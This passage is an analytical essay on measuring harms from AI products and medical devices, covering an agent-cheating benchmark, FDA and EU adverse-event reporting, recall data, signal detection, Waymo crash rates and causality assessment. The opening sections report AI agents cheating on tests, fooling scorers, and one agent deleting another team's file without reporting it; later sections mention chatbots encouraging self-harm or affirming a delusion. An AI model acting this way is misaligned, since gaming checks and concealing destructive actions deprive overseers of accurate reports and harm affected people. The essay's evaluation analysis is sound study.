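A reader can't tell from the headline score alone whether Astra cheated once or several times. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If every scenario had a single variant, each model would have had 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score fits, but the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't, so the runs must be divided in some other way. Gray Swan releases the full data for each model and environment, so this is a weakness of presentation more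 than of openness.

The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just outside that range, but its score also has an interval, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Flash differs from both by more than any plausible error.

An average can also hide the pattern of failure. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could use the first agent safely by avoiding one kind of task, but it would have to supervise the second on every task. The data for each environment help distinguish these cases, though five clean runs of a scenario are weak evidence, since the agent could still cheat there up to 45% of the time.

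The benchmark doesn't measure severity either. Faisal describes an agent meant to free up space in shared file storage that deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In the headline score, that run counts the same as one that fools the scorer but damages nothing. Trial authors create the same problem when they count serious bleeding together with bruises.

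As for unreported tests, the tracker has 78 model reports but cheating scores for only 20 models. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. If Gray Swan publishes everything, the missing scores are tests it didn't run, and a sentence on how it chose which models to test would explain the gaps. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which a promise to publish every result presumably wouldn't cover.

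### Compliance on paper

Trial authors' poor record of following their own checklists gives reason to doubt that any of this would change what developers do.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies gaps in AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so someone could grade a company's model while considering an offer from that company. The standard also can't address evaluators who write favorably because they hope to get access again. These are serious faults because an evaluator could comply and still be biased. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations captured, but the gaps don't show that any particular evaluator was biased.

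A deeper version of the objection is that a developer could satisfy every item in the table with a worthless test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published tests. Ten thousand runs, an exact version number and a well-chosen comparison model wouldn't solve either problem. This objection seems right, and it limits what a checklist can do. Medicine has an advantage that no reporting rule can supply, because investigators rarely disagree about whether a patient died, even when they disagree about the cause.

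Specific questions make it somewhat harder to comply with a checklist only on paper. An author can answer "describe your analysis of errors" with a vague sentence, but "How many runs, and how many did you exclude?" has to be answered with numbers, and a blank is easy to see. Publishing the raw records goes further. Efroni released every environment and every record of the agents' actions, so other researchers can recount the cheating themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data, but this leaves readers more dependent on Gray Swan's judgement about what counted as cheating.

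Disclosure about outside control can be just as specific. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they stated that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback. They also disclosed that they had worked only from the company's internal report.

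A developer could make an equally specific statement about its own tests, for example that it ran 40 and reported all 40. Any employee who remembers a forty-first could then show that the statement is false, whereas nobody can contradict a company that doesn't mention unreported tests.

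## Reports on devices already in use

Every test described so far has an end date. The stroke tool's trial stops after 2,000 patients, but several hundred hospitals may then use the tool for ten years. After the trial, the record of its failures depends on people noticing them and writing them down. The FDA receives more than two million reports of suspected device problems a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

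### Who reports in the United States

Many reports begin as complaints. Under the FDA's rules, a complaint is any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device on sale is faulty, such as a radiologist's call to the manufacturer about a swapped result. The manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one to decide whether to report it. If the device is imported, the importer has duties too.

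| Who knows of the event | Death | Serious injury | Dangerous malfunction that hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA, 30 days | FDA, 30 days | FDA, 30 days |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | Manufacturer only, 30 days |
| Hospital | FDA and manufacturer, 10 working days | Manufacturer, 10 working days | Optional |
| Patient or individual doctor | Optional | Optional | Optional |

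The shorter limit of five working days for manufacturers to report urgent risks also applies to any type of event the FDA has singled out. Hospitals also send the FDA a summary of their reports every January. A doctor's private office doesn't count as a hospital and has no duty to report.

Manufacturers write most of the reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) collected 10,624 reports on surgical robots and found that manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of them. So even when a hospital witnesses a failure, the FDA usually gets the company's account of it. To hear from hospitals more directly, the agency runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that send reports through a secure website, according to an August 2026 FDA newsletter.

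Since August 2018, some manufacturers have been able to group malfunctions into quarterly summaries. This saves paperwork when the same harmless fault keeps happening, but one entry can then stand for many failures. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 552 of the 903 AI products they studied were eligible for summary reporting.

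The Alternative Summary Reporting Program, an older scheme that ran from 1999 to April 2019, hid far more from the public. Companies sent the FDA summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. A surgeon who looked up a device there could find a handful of reports and reasonably conclude that it rarely failed. Journalists exposed the practice in 2019, and the FDA has since posted the old summaries as separate files.

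MAUDE holds the last ten years of reports, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Before publishing a report, the agency blacks out trade secrets and personal details. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* states that filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event. Companies would probably report even less without that assurance.

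In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single site meant to replace seven databases, including MAUDE, that cover products from vaccines to pet food. Device reports were due to move there by the end of May and be published in real time. The move may have been delayed, because in August *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. The new site changes how quickly the public sees a report but does not change the duty to report.

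A notice of 16 September 2026, listed in the FDA's *CDRH New*, could matter more for AI. It concerns exempting some radiology software from premarket notification, the step in which a manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. It covers software that detects or diagnoses disease on scans and software that alerts doctors to urgent cases, as the stroke tool does. If the FDA no longer reviewed such tools before sale, it would depend even more on reports afterwards.

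### The European system

European manufacturers had 30 days to report most serious incidents until the 2017 regulation cut the limit to 15. *Materiovigilance in Perspective* still gives the 30-day limit.

The EU requires manufacturers to report significant rises in minor incidents, a rule known as trend reporting that has no counterpart in the United States. Each manufacturer decides in advance how many such incidents it expects. Suppose the stroke tool's maker expects 20 complaints a quarter about slow results and gets 32. Chance alone would produce 32 or more in fewer than one quarter in a hundred, so the company may have to report the rise even though no single complaint was serious. The rule is weakened by letting manufacturers set their own baselines, because if the company had expected 30 complaints, 32 would not count as a significant rise.

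The public can't read most of what European regulators receive. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, found searchable public databases in only three countries: the United States, Britain and Australia. The British one contains field safety notices, which tell a manufacturer's customers about a correction and are not reports of individual events. EU regulators also publish such notices. Ren and colleagues gathered them from 18 European countries and found 179 separate notices about their AI devices.

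This is why nearly everything known about reports on AI devices comes from MAUDE.

### What the reports show about AI devices

MAUDE has no field for AI, so researchers have to search by name for each device on a list of AI devices. Their totals depend heavily on the list. Babic and colleagues linked their 943 reports to a list of 823 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, including one of a death, for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied. Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, counted products that consist of software alone and found 215 reports in five years, compared with 5.1 million for all devices.

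Most of the reports concern a few products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of their 943 reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown doesn't support a figure that high, because the four most-reported types of product account for only 776 reports (82%). A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275.

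Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these two devices may be more diligent about reporting than others, so the reports don't show that these are the two most dangerous AI devices in America. The hundreds of devices with no reports may work perfectly, they may have hardly any users, or their makers may be bad at handling complaints.

Many of the reports also leave out basic facts.

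| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

None of the AI device reports gives a location, but hardly any other device report does either. The omission matters more for AI, because a model that works well in a teaching hospital may do badly in a rural clinic with older scanners. The other three gaps are clearly wider for AI devices. Part of the reason may be that members of the public use the glucose monitor at home. In one report, the manufacturer, DarioHealth, noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, so it had too little information to investigate.

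Both deaths in the 943 reports involved users of the same monitor. In each case a spouse called the company to say that the user had died, and the report describes the death as unrelated to the device. But these reports don't show that AI devices have caused no deaths. An anonymous reporter elsewhere in MAUDE blamed insulin-dosing software for several bad outcomes, including one death, though the manufacturer could not confirm the events. Doctors may also never connect some deaths with a device. If the stroke tool missed a large clot and the patient died, the hospital could easily attribute the death to the stroke and might never check what the software had done.

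Many reports on AI devices have little to do with AI. A mammography machine accounts for 184 of 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, and most of those 184 describe mechanical problems, such as scanner arms that moved without a command. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 of the 266. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found a similar pattern in later data. Of 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include AI failures that nobody recognised.

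Of the same 266 reports, 18 described a problem with how someone used the device, and 10 of those involved harm to a patient. The other 248 described a problem with the device itself, and 33 of those involved harm. Reports of use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm.

Five of the 18 concerned a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks. All five users were having a heart attack when the monitor showed a normal rhythm. One had a completely blocked artery and put off getting help because of the result. The manufacturer called these use errors because the label lists what the monitor can't do. But someone with chest pain who reads "normal" on a heart monitor will naturally take it to mean their heart is fine.

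The fourfold difference probably overstates the danger of use errors. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, whereas a user who misreads a result and comes to no harm has little reason to tell anyone. Harmless use errors are therefore likely to be missing from the database. The estimate is also rough because it is based on 18 cases.

### Recalls

A recall is a stronger sign of trouble than a report, because it means the manufacturer has decided that something needs fixing. A recall doesn't always take the product off the market, since a software update can count as one. Ren and colleagues followed their 903 devices until August 2024. By then, companies had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. Ren and colleagues then checked which devices had appeared in MAUDE or in a European safety notice.

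| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices that appeared in at least one source were about ten times as likely to be recalled as those that appeared in neither. This is weaker evidence that reports identify faulty products than it first appears, because the link is partly circular. Manufacturers use European safety notices to announce corrections, so a notice and a recall can record the same decision. The figures also don't show whether the MAUDE reports came before or after the recalls.

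The 22 recalled devices that appeared in neither source are harder to interpret. Their makers may have found the faults through their own testing, before anyone outside had anything to report. Hospitals may have seen failures and not reported them, or someone may have filed a report under a product name that the search didn't match. The table does show that an empty MAUDE search is poor evidence that an AI device is sound, since the search would have found no reports for 29 of the 43 recalled devices.

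Ren and colleagues also compared recall rates for devices with and without a clinical performance study. Manufacturers recalled 13 of the 505 devices that had one (2.6%) and 17 of the 218 that did not (7.8%). The rate was 7.2% among another 180 devices for which this information was missing.

Clinical studies may well catch faults before sale, but the two groups of devices also differ in other ways that could contribute to the threefold difference. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware has many more ways to break. Ren and colleagues built a statistical model to allow for such differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the model gives a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study (plausible range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges overlap almost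 completely, so the data are compatible with clinical studies having a useful effect or no effect.

Recall rates are also a flawed measure of safety because companies start most recalls themselves. A careless manufacturer that never investigates complaints could have a lower recall rate than a conscientious one.

### Late, missing and misfiled reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, tested compliance with the 30-day limit. For reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the report arrived. There were 4,432,548 reports, and BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

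- 71% arrived on time.
- 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days.
- 9.1% took more than 180 days.
- About 15% had a missing or invalid date, so nobody can tell.

BMJ Group says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total makes sense only if it includes the 685,094 reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports are known to have been late, or 16% of those with usable dates. These late reports include 1,004 reports of deaths.

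Late reports made up 22.4% of all reports for the highest risk class of devices and 6.9% for the lowest. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a regulator could start with those. The true number of late reports could be higher, because manufacturers themselves supply the date from which the delay is counted.

Reporting does not seem to be improving. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study published in November. Its researchers concluded that the FDA had allowed some companies to submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

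Companies also file reports in the wrong category. Alemzadeh and colleagues used software to read the descriptions in reports on surgical robots, and checked its output by hand. They found 160 reports that described an injury to a patient but were labelled "malfunction" or "other". Adding these to the 1,391 reports correctly labelled as injuries would raise the number of injuries by more than a tenth, though some of the 160 injuries may have been minor.

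Misfiling can also make a device look worse than it is. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who got a reassuring result from heart-scan software but later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company, HeartFlow, filed the event as an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and the software had worked properly. The company may have reported more than it needed to, and anyone who counts labels without reading the descriptions will blame the software.

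Even an accurate report may be hard to find, because the FDA's codes for types of problem suit hardware better than AI. In the FDA's raw counts for late April to late August 2026, the most common code, for implants that failed to bond with bone, had 172,790 entries. "Computer software problem" had 11,850, and a code meaning that no suitable term was available had 15,295. If an AI tool misread a scan, the manufacturer might well choose "incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or readings", which had 156,996 entries, including reports on glucose meters and thermometers.

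Nobody knows how many failures go unreported. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* repeats an estimate that in 1996 as few as 0.5% of medical device errors led to a report. That estimate predates most of the present system, so it's best treated as a sign that the share reported can be tiny. Kale, Dattani and colleagues list the usual reasons for not reporting: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon.

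AI devices can also fail in ways that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues imagine software that is supposed to help emergency doctors decide whom to see first, but gives such unhelpful advice that they stop looking at it. The software has failed, but no patient is hurt and no doctor thinks of it as a malfunction, so nobody tells the manufacturer or the FDA.

### A navigation system for sinus surgery

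The Reuters investigation shows what someone can and can't learn from MAUDE about one AI product, the TruDi Navigation System. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker at the time, a Johnson & Johnson unit called Acclarent, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm.

By then, TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have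 sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

Integra is right about what a report proves. Reports rose from about three to about 25 a year, but MAUDE doesn't record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, so some or all of the rise could come from wider use. Publicity and legal action can also generate reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that manufacturers had filed 40 reports on surgical robots after learning of the events from articles or legal disputes.

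Still, a rise this large right after a major software change would justify an investigation. An investigator would want to know, for each operation, which software version the surgeon was using, whether the AI feature was on, and how far the displayed position was from the real one. The manufacturer is best placed to find out. If the reporting form had fields for the first two facts, outsiders could at least separate events involving the AI from the rest.

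Reuters also found reports alleging errors by the algorithm itself. According to one, Sonio Detect, which helps analyse ultrasound images of fetuses, was labelling body parts wrongly. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the software, said the report did not indicate any safety issue. At least 16 others alleged that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, attributing some of the others to the way data were displayed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so readers of MAUDE have to take the company's word that the other 15 reports were mistaken.

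### Reports that led to corrections

Reports sometimes get products fixed. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, are the best-known example. After the FDA received tens of thousands of reports, many about software faults and confusing controls, it began in 2010 to press manufacturers for more evidence that new pumps were safe. The large number of reports helped because the same faults kept appearing across many hospitals and several brands.

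A maker of AI software for planning radiotherapy wrote in two of its reports that the device had worked as designed, but that the company would consider changes to prevent similar mistakes by users. MAUDE doesn't show whether the company made the changes.

Everhart and colleagues accept that MAUDE often informs the FDA's safety decisions, despite the flaws they found in it. Tracing a particular decision to particular reports is much harder. For example, the FDA's August newsletter lists a correction to ResMed's Astral ventilator, but the list doesn't show whether a hospital's report prompted the correction or the company found the fault itself.

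The existing devices most similar to the stroke tool are programs that look for blocked arteries on brain scans. The FDA has written to doctors to warn that some users may not understand what these programs are for and could miss a diagnosis as a result. The search that produced the 266 reports on machine-learning devices included known products of this kind but found no reports of such a problem.

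## What reports show about frequency and cause

An empty search for a stroke tool is hard to interpret because the number of reports about any product depends on three things:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

Comparing failure rates from reports requires knowing how many people use each system and what share of failures they report. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports of harm from Chatbot A, which has 100 million users, and 50 from Chatbot B, which has 5 million. A has four times as many reports, but B has five times as many per user (10 per million, compared with 2 for A). If B has a report button under every reply and its users report half of all failures, while A's users report one in twenty, the true rates would be 40 failures per million users for A and 20 for B.

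Dividing by the number of users corrects for how many people use a product, but not for how readily they report. The comparison also depends on the unit. If B's users each have ten times as many conversations as A's, B gets half as many reports per conversation as A, even though it gets five times as many per user. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might want the rate per user, while an engineer comparing the models would probably want the rate per conversation.

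### When testers find no failures

A developer that has tested 10,000 conversations without a failure knows exactly how many conversations it tested, but the true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

Suppose each of n conversations has the same probability p of failing, regardless of how the others went. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

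(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications, but advised using it only for more than 30 patients. For the 12 failed attacks assumed earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule would give an upper bound of 25% on the success rate, while the exact bound is 22%.

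For 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is compatible with as many as 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To rule out more than 100 failures in 100 million, the developer would need about 3 million clean conversations.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the tests resemble real use. If any of these assumptions is false, the bound can be far too low. For example, if 100 testers each had 100 conversations on a favourite theme, in the worst case all of a tester's conversations would succeed or fail together. The developer would then have only 100 independent results, and the bound would rise to 3%, or 3 million failures in 100 million conversations. If the testers noticed only half of the failures, the original bound would double to 60,000 failures.

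No formula corrects for tests that don't resemble real use. Testing a model with ten thousand short, polite questions reveals little about how it responds to someone who has been arguing with it for 300 messages. A record of no failures in one version of a model also doesn't show that an updated version will have none.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, but they can still check whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a table of four counts. Here is an invented version for chatbots.

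| | Reports of encouraging self-harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New chatbot | a = 20 | b = 80 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

The ratio is [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]. Self-harm accounts for 20 of the 100 reports about the new chatbot (20%) and 100 of the 10,000 reports about the others (1%), so the ratio is 20. A common rule is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-square statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. The chi-square here is about 288, a very strong signal.

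The new chatbot's high ratio does not mean that it is 20 times as likely to encourage self-harm. Suppose it has 10 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million combined. The new chatbot would then have 2 self-harm reports per million users, and the others would have 10. Its ratio would be high only because its users report few other problems.

Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes two patterns in drug reports. People report a harm more often once it becomes known (the notoriety effect), and reports rise just after a product's launch and then fall (the Weber effect). If a developer replaces a chatbot's model every few months, the chatbot might never get past the launch period.

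Reports about one product can also hide a problem with another. Suppose a famous court case prompts 2,000 more reports about one of the other chatbots, 1,900 of them about self-harm. Self-harm now accounts for 2,000 of the 12,000 reports about the comparison group, and the new chatbot's ratio drops from 20 to 1.2. It no longer meets the threshold, even though nothing about it has changed. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, this masking is seldom important in large drug databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. A young AI database with a few thousand entries would be more vulnerable to it.

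False alarms are another problem, because anyone with an online calculator can run hundreds of comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had found by comparing reports this way, and found none that confirmed any of them. Hardly anyone had checked, so the lack of confirmation doesn't show that the 56 were false. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

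Cutroneo and colleagues still consider the method irreplaceable for quickly finding rare, unpredictable reactions that are seldom caused by anything other than a drug. A comparable AI failure might be an agent deleting a company's database without being asked. The method would be poorly suited to depression, which is common among people who have never used a chatbot. In both cases, someone has to read the reports before treating a high ratio as evidence of danger.

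### Estimating exposure to AI

For most AI harms, nobody publishes the number of people, conversations or decisions involved. Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to estimate the denominator for their study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
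| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the probability that the pattern was mitigating was only 58.6%. There was a 9.8% chance that harm per conversation was rising, and in the remaining cases they could not classify the trend.

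Mengesha and colleagues took the falling share from OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT and applied it to every chatbot, so it is not independent evidence that chatbots improved. The figures implied bad responses in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Incident reports supplied only a minimum, far below the estimate of 4 million. OpenAI measured the shares on "challenging" conversations, so the totals are probably too high. The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals, provided OpenAI measured each version in the same way.

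The method works even worse for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked news-based incident counts against compulsory reports, which is rarely possible. (The two teams share three members, so their similar views on exposure are not independent.) California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The paper compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for delays in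 news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most.

The study also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Someone following the news-based database would therefore have learned almost nothing about when collisions were frequent.

Abraham and colleagues also used mileage to calculate incident rates. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. But a trend that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed, so it is weak evidence that the cars got safer.

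Abraham and colleagues had no equivalent of mileage for deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that programmers had given to eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a kind of public bookmark. They show interest in a tool but don't measure how many fake videos people made with it, and one fraudster could make thousands. Abraham and colleagues accept that with this denominator their results describe patterns of reporting rather than risk.

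### Waymo's crash rate

A much better denominator is available for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo did the following analysis itself.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
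| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about 3 serious crashes, against an expected 58. The serious-crash comparison is less precise because it is based on so few crashes, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

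To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo used police records from the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

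Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both drivers' miles are in the denominator. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with the human rate per crash would therefore make Waymo's rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative to human drivers, as it should. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

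Waymo has an interest in the result, but it couldn't choose which injury crashes to count, because a federal order requires it to report them all and the road safety agency can investigate gaps. Waymo also publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. The more serious limitation is the comparison group, which includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash far less than the average driver on the same streets, but they don't show that the cars would crash less than a sober driver in a new car.

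A chatbot developer could count conversations as easily as Waymo counts miles. It would be much harder to find out how many users had a mental health crisis, and how many similar people had one without using a chatbot.

### Did the product cause the harm?

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This works because it compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, who also have crashes that are someone else's fault. A single report allows no such comparison, so someone must judge whether the product caused the harm. Babic and colleagues point out that a person can die while using a device without the device causing the death, and that a death the device did cause may have nothing to do with its AI.

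Drug safety specialists often make this judgement using a set of categories from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) give the criteria in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
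| Certain | Plausible | Illness or other drugs cannot explain the event | The response to stopping fits, and so does the response to restarting if that test is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | The response to stopping is reasonable; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Illness or other drugs could also explain it | Information on stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | No requirement |

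The "certain" label also requires the event to be a specific, recognised medical condition or drug effect. Two other labels cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

Suppose a patient develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. The rash clears when she stops the drug and returns when another doctor prescribes it again. The return of the rash is strong evidence that the antibiotic caused it, because an unrelated illness would be unlikely to come and go with the drug. Doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a serious reaction, so most cases lack this evidence.

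Experts using these categories often disagree. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), pairs of experienced specialists rated 48 suspected drug reactions and chose the same category in 34 cases. Of the 96 ratings, 64 were "possible" or "unlikely" and 8 were "definite", the study's term for "certain". Agreement fell to 22 cases with a more rigid flowchart, so stricter instructions don't necessarily help.

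Junqueira and colleagues are wary of attribution in trial reports for similar reasons. Causes are hard to determine, investigators apply their methods inconsistently, and knowing who received which treatment can bias their judgment. In a survey during the development of CONSORT Harms, respondents rejected a separate item on attribution methods. Authors who divide harms into attributed and unattributed ones should still explain who decided and how, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials in leading journals, 89% of which did not report who made the decision. A trial can largely avoid these problems by reporting every event in both groups.

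### A chatbot user in hospital

A report about the man who stopped drinking his water because he thought it was poisoned has no control group, so it cannot establish whether he would have stopped without the chatbot. Suppose the developer has a complete log showing that the chatbot agreed on 3 May that the water was probably unsafe, and that the man wrote on 5 May that he had stopped drinking it. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having influenced him, and the log records it more precisely than most patients could remember when they took a pill.

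The log also shows that he already believed in the poison when he first wrote to the chatbot. It can't show whether he had stopped taking psychiatric medication in April, or what he had read elsewhere. In hospital he stops using the chatbot and recovers, but doctors also give him fluids and treat his delusion, so it's unclear which change helped. Sending him back to the chatbot to see whether he would again stop drinking would be unethical. On this evidence, "possible" is the right category. "Probable" might be right for a user with no history of delusions whose chatbot had introduced the idea, if doctors found no other likely cause.

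Engineers, however, can restart the model as often as they like. They can give it the conversation up to 3 May and generate 1,000 new replies. The number that agree with the delusion shows whether the original reply was typical of the model (400, for example) or a rare failure (only one). They can also remove the chatbot's earlier agreement from the log to test whether it contributed to the original reply.

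Because the model's output is partly random, a few replays prove little. If the model agrees with the delusion once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 replays would show this. By the rule of three, 100 replays without a failure rule out only a rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

The engineers also need the same version of the model, with the same settings, hidden instructions and saved memories of the user. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT responded badly in most self-harm conversations at first, but in 8% a few months later. An investigator who replayed a July conversation on October's version could therefore mistake a response that was typical in July for a rare one.

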